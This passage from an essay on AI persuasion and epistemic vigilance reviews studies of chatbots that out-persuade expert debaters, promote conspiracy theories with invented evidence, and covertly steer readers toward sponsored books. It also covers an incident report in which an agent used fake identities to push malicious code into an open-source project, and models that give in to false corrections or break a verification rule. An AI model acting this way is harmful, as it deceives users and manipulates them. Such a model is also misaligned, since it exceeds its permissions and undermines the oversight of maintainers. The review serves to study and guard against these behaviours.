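Human persuaders use facts too, so the next question is whether the best of them can match AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

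| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | about 13 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. Forty-three debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive.

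Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

In a final experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. Donations are useful evidence because, as Mercier points out, people often don't act on what they say they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI conversations increased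 the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most.

The researchers never told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, so participants had little information on which to base source vigilance. They had plenty of content to evaluate, but their content vigilance was poor. Their ratings of how far their partner had "lied or made things up" were almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants' sense of having learned a lot.

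### When the AI argues for a falsehood

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that Americans who debated a conspiracy theory with a chatbot became much less confident in it. Most earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had small or moderate effects, according to *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). The 2024 result suggested that even people with strange beliefs will give them up if shown good enough evidence. But the chatbot always argued against the theory, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would have been as persuasive arguing for it.

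In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. An automated check found that 91 per cent of the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against a theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The ordinary version had almost the same effects. One participant was 49 per cent sure that the government controls behaviour with chemtrails, chemicals supposedly released in aircraft trails, and 99 per cent sure after talking to ordinary GPT-4o.

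People also thought the AI's arguments were slightly better when it was promoting the theory. A filter for bad arguments should have roughly the opposite effect. Flattery may partly explain this, since the AI was agreeing that a theory they half believed was worth taking seriously.

Truth did have some advantages. Of the people who heard the unsafeguarded model argue against a theory, 16 per cent moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard it argue for one. When the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of the theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at about 11. In some conversations it stopped promoting the theory and argued against it instead.

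Even so, 4.6 points is more than nothing. An AI can also mislead without saying anything false. Most of GPT-4o's claims in support of conspiracy theories were accurate, with or without the instruction. It could pick out suspicious-looking facts and leave out the context, much as Susy did when she told Mary about the woman at the cinema, and checking each claim separately wouldn't reveal the omission.

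In a last experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence.

| Model, when told to argue for the theory | Change in belief (points) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. The listeners were the same sort of people for every model, so a choice by the model's developer protected those who talked to GPT-5.2. Among the three models that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims persuaded people the most. This again suggests that persuasion doesn't depend on lies, though three models are too few to show it.

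Participants were more careful about what they would tell others. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a mock social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Among those who heard the case for it, the proportion rose by no more than 9 points with any model, and none of the rises was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to pass on something that may be false, partly because it could damage their reputations. If so, an AI can change what people privately believe more easily than what they are willing to vouch for.

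### Counting claims without checking them

Persuasion by evidence can show vigilance working or being exploited, depending on what the listener can check. A vigilant listener should move towards a position when someone gives good reasons for it. But nobody can verify 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. In that time, a listener can only judge whether each claim sounds plausible, whether it supports the conclusion, and roughly how many claims there are.

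A listener learns less from the number of claims than she might expect. Suppose 60 facts support a true position and 20 support a false one. A debater with time for five claims can use only facts, whichever side she is on. An AI with time for 37 can do so only for the true position. For the false one, it runs out of facts after 20 and has to stop or invent the other 17. A listener who could spot the inventions would learn more from arguing with the AI than with the debater, but one who can't will hear 37 plausible claims for either position if the AI invents the rest.

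The experiments mostly involved listeners of the second sort. This also explains why the instruction to be accurate helped so much, since it filtered out what participants couldn't filter out themselves, or at least the outright falsehoods.

Knowledge of the issue gave some protection, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about it and 7.0 among those who knew less. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, and frequent users were harder to persuade. The result for frequent users is mild evidence against Maynard's speculation that experienced users are more exposed, although using a chatbot often doesn't make someone sophisticated.

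Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations, and found no sign that the AI's effects had worn off sooner than the human persuaders'. In the 2,782 people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. If the AI's long, instant replies had worked by giving people no time to object, its effects should have worn off sooner, because opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster. There was no detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months after the first.

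These effects are much smaller than the immediate ones. In the 2025 trials, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A single conversation therefore seems to have little effect left within a year, which is reassuring about one-off campaigns. We can infer little from this about people who talk to the same chatbot every day, because nobody in these trials kept hearing the argument.

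### Does it help to say who is speaking, and why?

A label saying that an AI wrote a message is the simplest form of disclosure, and it could give listeners a reason to discount the speaker when they can't judge the claims. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), however, labels naming an AI or a human author had no significant effect on how far messages about public policies persuaded readers, or on how accurate readers thought the messages were. The messages moved readers by 9.7 points on average, and nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it.

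Other results are mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were attributed to an AI rather than a human, and another in which the difference was minimal. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories equally well whether people thought it was a machine or a person. But when Ballot and colleagues tried this with theories about COVID-19, belief fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person. People who knew it was an AI also considered it less neutral. The results may have differed because health is more personal than the Kennedy assassination, or because people grew warier of AI between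 the two studies.

A label of this kind identifies the speaker as an AI without disclosing its purpose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether disclosing the purpose as well makes a difference. The researchers had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. One book in five was secretly "sponsored", and the researchers picked these at random, so there was no reason to think they were better than the rest. On the search page, which listed sponsored books near the top, 22 per cent of people chose one. When the chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61 per cent did. Another group got a warning that the chatbot would promote certain books, and saw the word "Sponsored" beside each of them. In this group 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book, and the difference from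 61 per cent was not statistically significant.

Choosing a novel is a low-stakes decision, and some readers may not have cared who was paying as long as the book sounded good. But without the warning, only 22 per cent said they had noticed any bias. This fell to 15 per cent when the model had instructions to hide its aim, though the hidden approach also sold fewer sponsored books (41 per cent).

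Telling people that an AI favours the opposing political party has a clearer effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had GPT-4.1 argue with 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of its politicians. Their agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, 28 per cent less than the 1.20-point fall among people who had no warning. The warned participants also wrote more and argued back more.

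Suspicion of the speaker led people to scrutinize the argument more closely, as the theory of source vigilance predicts. It also made them less accurate by the experiment's standard, because GPT-4.1 was giving the economists' view and had instructions to be truthful. The COVID-19 debates have the same drawback. General suspicion of a speaker lowers belief in its true claims as well as its false ones, and these experiments can't show whether a warning would help people distinguish between them. Testing that would require the AI to tell some participants the truth and mislead others.

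### Checking the claim, or having an AI check it

A listener who can inspect what a speaker recommends has less need to judge the speaker. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents on a hacking exercise, with internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The apparent supporters were all one source, but the maintainer could read the code without relying on any of them. AISI warns that in several of the cases it found, the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is outside these test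 conditions.

Most people can't read code, and nobody has time to look up every claim in a fast conversation, but another AI could do both. In the 2025 persuasion trials, the AI fact-checker's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional human checkers. As an illustration with invented error rates, suppose a checker catches 80 per cent of false claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of true ones. If a conversation had 22 claims, 30 per cent of them false, the checker would miss about one false claim and wrongly flag about two true ones. The user would be much better off with about seven flagged claims to think about than with 22 unmarked ones.

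Corrections from a second AI can also reverse the effect. After the unsafeguarded GPT-4o had promoted a conspiracy theory, another copy of the model told participants that they had been misled and rebutted the first copy's false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99 per cent sure about chemtrails after talking to the ordinary version ended at 10 per cent. But participants followed the correcting AI about as readily as the misleading one. They were better informed afterwards because the researchers had told the correcting AI to be honest.

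A checker also has to cope with pressure, since a user who has just been persuaded may argue with it. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested this on seven models. A simulated user disagreed with a model's answer, sometimes when it was wrong and sometimes when it was right. A vigilant model should give in to the valid corrections and resist the others. To measure this, the researchers used

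*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is how often the model gives in to users who are right, *F* is how often it gives in to users who are wrong, and *z* converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A model that gives in to 90 per cent of users who are right and 70 per cent of those who are wrong scores 0.76. One that gives in to 60 and 10 per cent scores 1.53, although it accepts fewer valid corrections. A model that gives in equally often to both scores zero.

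Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 scored between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek's model and three small ones from the Ministral family scored below 0.9, and Llama 3.3 gave in to almost everybody, so its score meant little. More forceful wording had little effect. But when the user cited a textbook without describing its contents, five of the seven models gave in more readily than to plain disagreement, and four became worse at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. People made a similar mistake when they trusted a chatbot's answers more because of irrelevant citations.

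Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to change an answer only if the evidence supported the change. When users claimed authority, this instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to users who were wrong from 97 to 11 per cent, but it also reduced how often Llama gave in to users who were right from 99 to 38 per cent. As with the warnings about political bias, the instruction mostly made the listener harder to persuade.

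Resisting pressure isn't enough to guard against a misleading selection of true claims. A checker would also have to ask why the persuader chose those facts. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) examines this side of vigilance in language models, and separates judging what a speaker knows from judging its intentions and what it could gain by deceiving. *Under the Influence* (2026) examines models' vigilance while they carry out tasks for a user, where bad advice can lead to bad actions as well as bad answers.

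Several models did much better when they had something to check. In another experiment by Basta and colleagues, the models acted as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven, including some that had readily abandoned correct answers, never made the change without that confirmation, whatever the customer claimed. Ministral's smallest model broke the rule, mostly for customers who claimed to be in authority. An AI checker is likewise likely to be most useful when it can open the cited page or run the code instead of weighing one party's word against the other's.
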